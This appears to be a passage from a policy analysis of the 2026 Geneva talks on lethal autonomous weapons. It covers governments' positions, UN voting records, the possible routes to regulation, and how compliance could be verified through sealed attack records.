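Early news reports gave conflicting accounts of the result. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) called the mandate unresolved, but it was published on the afternoon of Friday 20 November, while the talks were still going on. RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Genève* (2026) said on Saturday that the talks had ended without an accord, though it added that they would continue. The talks did reach a decision, so this report is correct only if "accord" means a decision to negotiate a treaty.

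The Japanese report dates the end of the conference to 20 November, the scheduled last day. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a swissinfo report that it ended in the early hours of 21 November, after negotiations through the night. The dates probably differ because diplomats who overrun often "stop the clock" and treat the meeting as if it were still the same day, as In den Bosch proposed doing in September.

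### What governments want

The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that a non-binding text would be best because governments could revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It has held this position since at least 2021, when it proposed a "code of conduct", according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). Treaties can indeed take years to enter into force, but the United States also wanted five years for the work, ending with a report to the next review conference in 2031. A protocol drafted on the seven states' schedule could be in force before the first American version was due.

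Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and says that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war. It wants the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions" and considers any other forum counterproductive. Jurist reported that Russia also raised procedural objections at the conference. A group limited to discussion suits Russia well because it is already using drones that reportedly choose their own targets.

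Israel has long taken a similar view of existing law, and it voted against the UN resolution calling for negotiations in October.

China's position is less clear. It supports developing new rules within the CCW, but in September it asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. To count as unacceptable, a weapon must have several features at once, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it kills indiscriminately. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support this ban without giving up much.

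India wants the group to take plenty of time to continue its deliberations, and to become a place where states compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. It argues that countries face different security conditions and that rules should not stigmatise new technology or obstruct civilian research. Comparing national practice would be useful whatever the motive, because little is public about how armies review these weapons.

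European governments are divided. France and Germany backed a 2022 proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. Armies do not want weapons their commanders cannot control, so the prohibition might cover almost nothing, and most of the effect would come from the regulations. France said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work for one that every country could join. Switzerland wants a binding treaty, perhaps with non-binding guidance alongside it.

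Austria, Belgium and Ireland went further and joined the seven states that asked for a protocol. The seven argued that states should settle the remaining disputes during negotiations instead of discussing them again. Austria had already warned that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. Panama doubted that the group was worth keeping if it only repeated ten years of discussion, and suggested that in that case it should meet only five days a year.

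Support for negotiations grew quickly during the year. In March, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements rose from over 40 to over 70, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them. Halfway through the conference, the coalition published a higher count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to Jurist, these 98 states support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment than asking for talks to start at once.

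### Why large majorities have not produced a treaty

The UN General Assembly, unlike the CCW, can decide by majority. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the elements, with a view to negotiations |
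| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations in the CCW |

The full Assembly's votes were similar, at 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against in 2024, while the United States voted in favour. The main change in 2025 was that the United States and Israel joined the opponents. The same five countries voted no on 29 October 2026, when China abstained.

These resolutions are recommendations. The 2026 resolution asked CCW members to negotiate, and three weeks later they met under a rule that let any single member block a decision. Of the five states that opposed the resolution, all but North Korea are CCW members. Voting yes also commits a government to very little. The 163 votes in favour far exceed the 98 states on the campaigners' list, partly because some UN members do not belong to the CCW, but probably also because some governments will endorse negotiations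 at the UN in New York without pressing for them at the CCW in Geneva.

The UN General Assembly could start treaty negotiations itself. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have had enough votes to do the same since 2024, but they have lacked a finished text and have so far been unwilling to go ahead without the countries that build the weapons.

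### A protocol, a separate treaty or a declaration

A CCW protocol is the only one of the three routes with a record of binding all the main military powers. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all joined the protocol on blinding lasers, although they gave up little by doing so. To get a protocol on autonomous weapons, supporters need those five not to block it in 2028 and then to join it. Panama has suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of members can call a conference to consider a new protocol. That would get around a refusal to start negotiations, but probably not a refusal to adopt the result, because CCW states have always adopted protocols by consensus. The most likely protocol would therefore be close to the September report and require little of Russia or the United States beyond what they say they already do.

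States that want stronger rules could negotiate outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. After CCW talks on cluster munitions stalled in 2006, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and they adopted a ban in May 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine. Bans can still influence countries outside them, though this influence seems to weaken when a war is going badly. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, but it agreed to send Ukraine some in 2024.

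A separate treaty on autonomous weapons might have even less influence than the mine ban, because armies had used mines for decades and the injuries were visible, while few people have seen a confirmed attack by an autonomous weapon. Some supporters of binding rules also dislike the idea. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate now but cautioned against moving the talks out of the CCW, and South Korea, which has not joined the mine ban either, warned that separate efforts would weaken each other. Even so, the possibility of moving the talks gives supporters some leverage. The Oslo talks on cluster munitions, held outside the CCW, helped push CCW members to negotiate their own protocol, though that attempt failed in 2011.

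A political declaration would be the quickest route and the one most likely to include the United States, which issued its own on military AI in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed the US declaration, but Russia and China have not. Declarations can spread useful practices such as legal reviews and realistic testing. However, they are not legally binding, and a new administration can quickly abandon one.

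For states that want to restrain the armies most likely to use these weapons, the CCW is worth two more years of negotiation. If the group recommends another non-binding text in 2028, waiting for the next review conference in 2031 would be hard to justify. A separate treaty would then at least bind its members and give them a common standard for judging other states.

### How anyone could check

Autonomy is much harder to inspect than landmines, because the same drone, camera and chip can wait for an operator to choose a target or select one without human input, depending on the software. Inspectors can count mines and watch soldiers blow them up, and states have destroyed more than 50 million under the mine ban.

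If 5% of an army's 10,000 drones contain a banned part, an inspector who examines 100 at random has only a 0.6% chance of finding none of those drones (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). If the banned item is software, the army can remove it from every drone before the visit and reinstall it the next day, so the same inspection would reveal almost nothing. Reading the source code would not solve this, and governments are unlikely to allow it. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record in September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

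A rule based on a weapon's capabilities, like the description in the September report, does not help much either, because inspectors would have to treat most modern drones as suspect or accept the owner's word about the software.

Records of attacks are more promising. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including the operator's decision. It could work like this:

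1. The control station stores the video, the operator's command and the time.
2. A computer calculates a digest of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The army sends only the digest to an international body, so it gives away no secrets.
4. If investigators later question a strike, the army hands over that one file, and they check it against the digest.

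Requiring armies to record each approval at the time of the attack would prevent them from inventing one months after hitting a bus. The record would not prove that the operator had looked carefully, or that the army had recorded every attack. An army could also have someone press a button while the drone chose the target. A missing record would still be informative, because a government that could produce files for 500 strikes but not for the one that killed civilians would need to explain why.

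Investigators can check compliance by examining wreckage, without the army's cooperation. Ukrainian investigators reported finding target-recognition code in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July. An army that expected such investigations could encrypt its software or have the drone erase it on impact, but some weapons fail to explode and some soldiers disclose what they know. Such evidence would rarely expose a few secret tests, but it could expose the use of thousands of autonomous drones, which is the violation a treaty would most need to detect.
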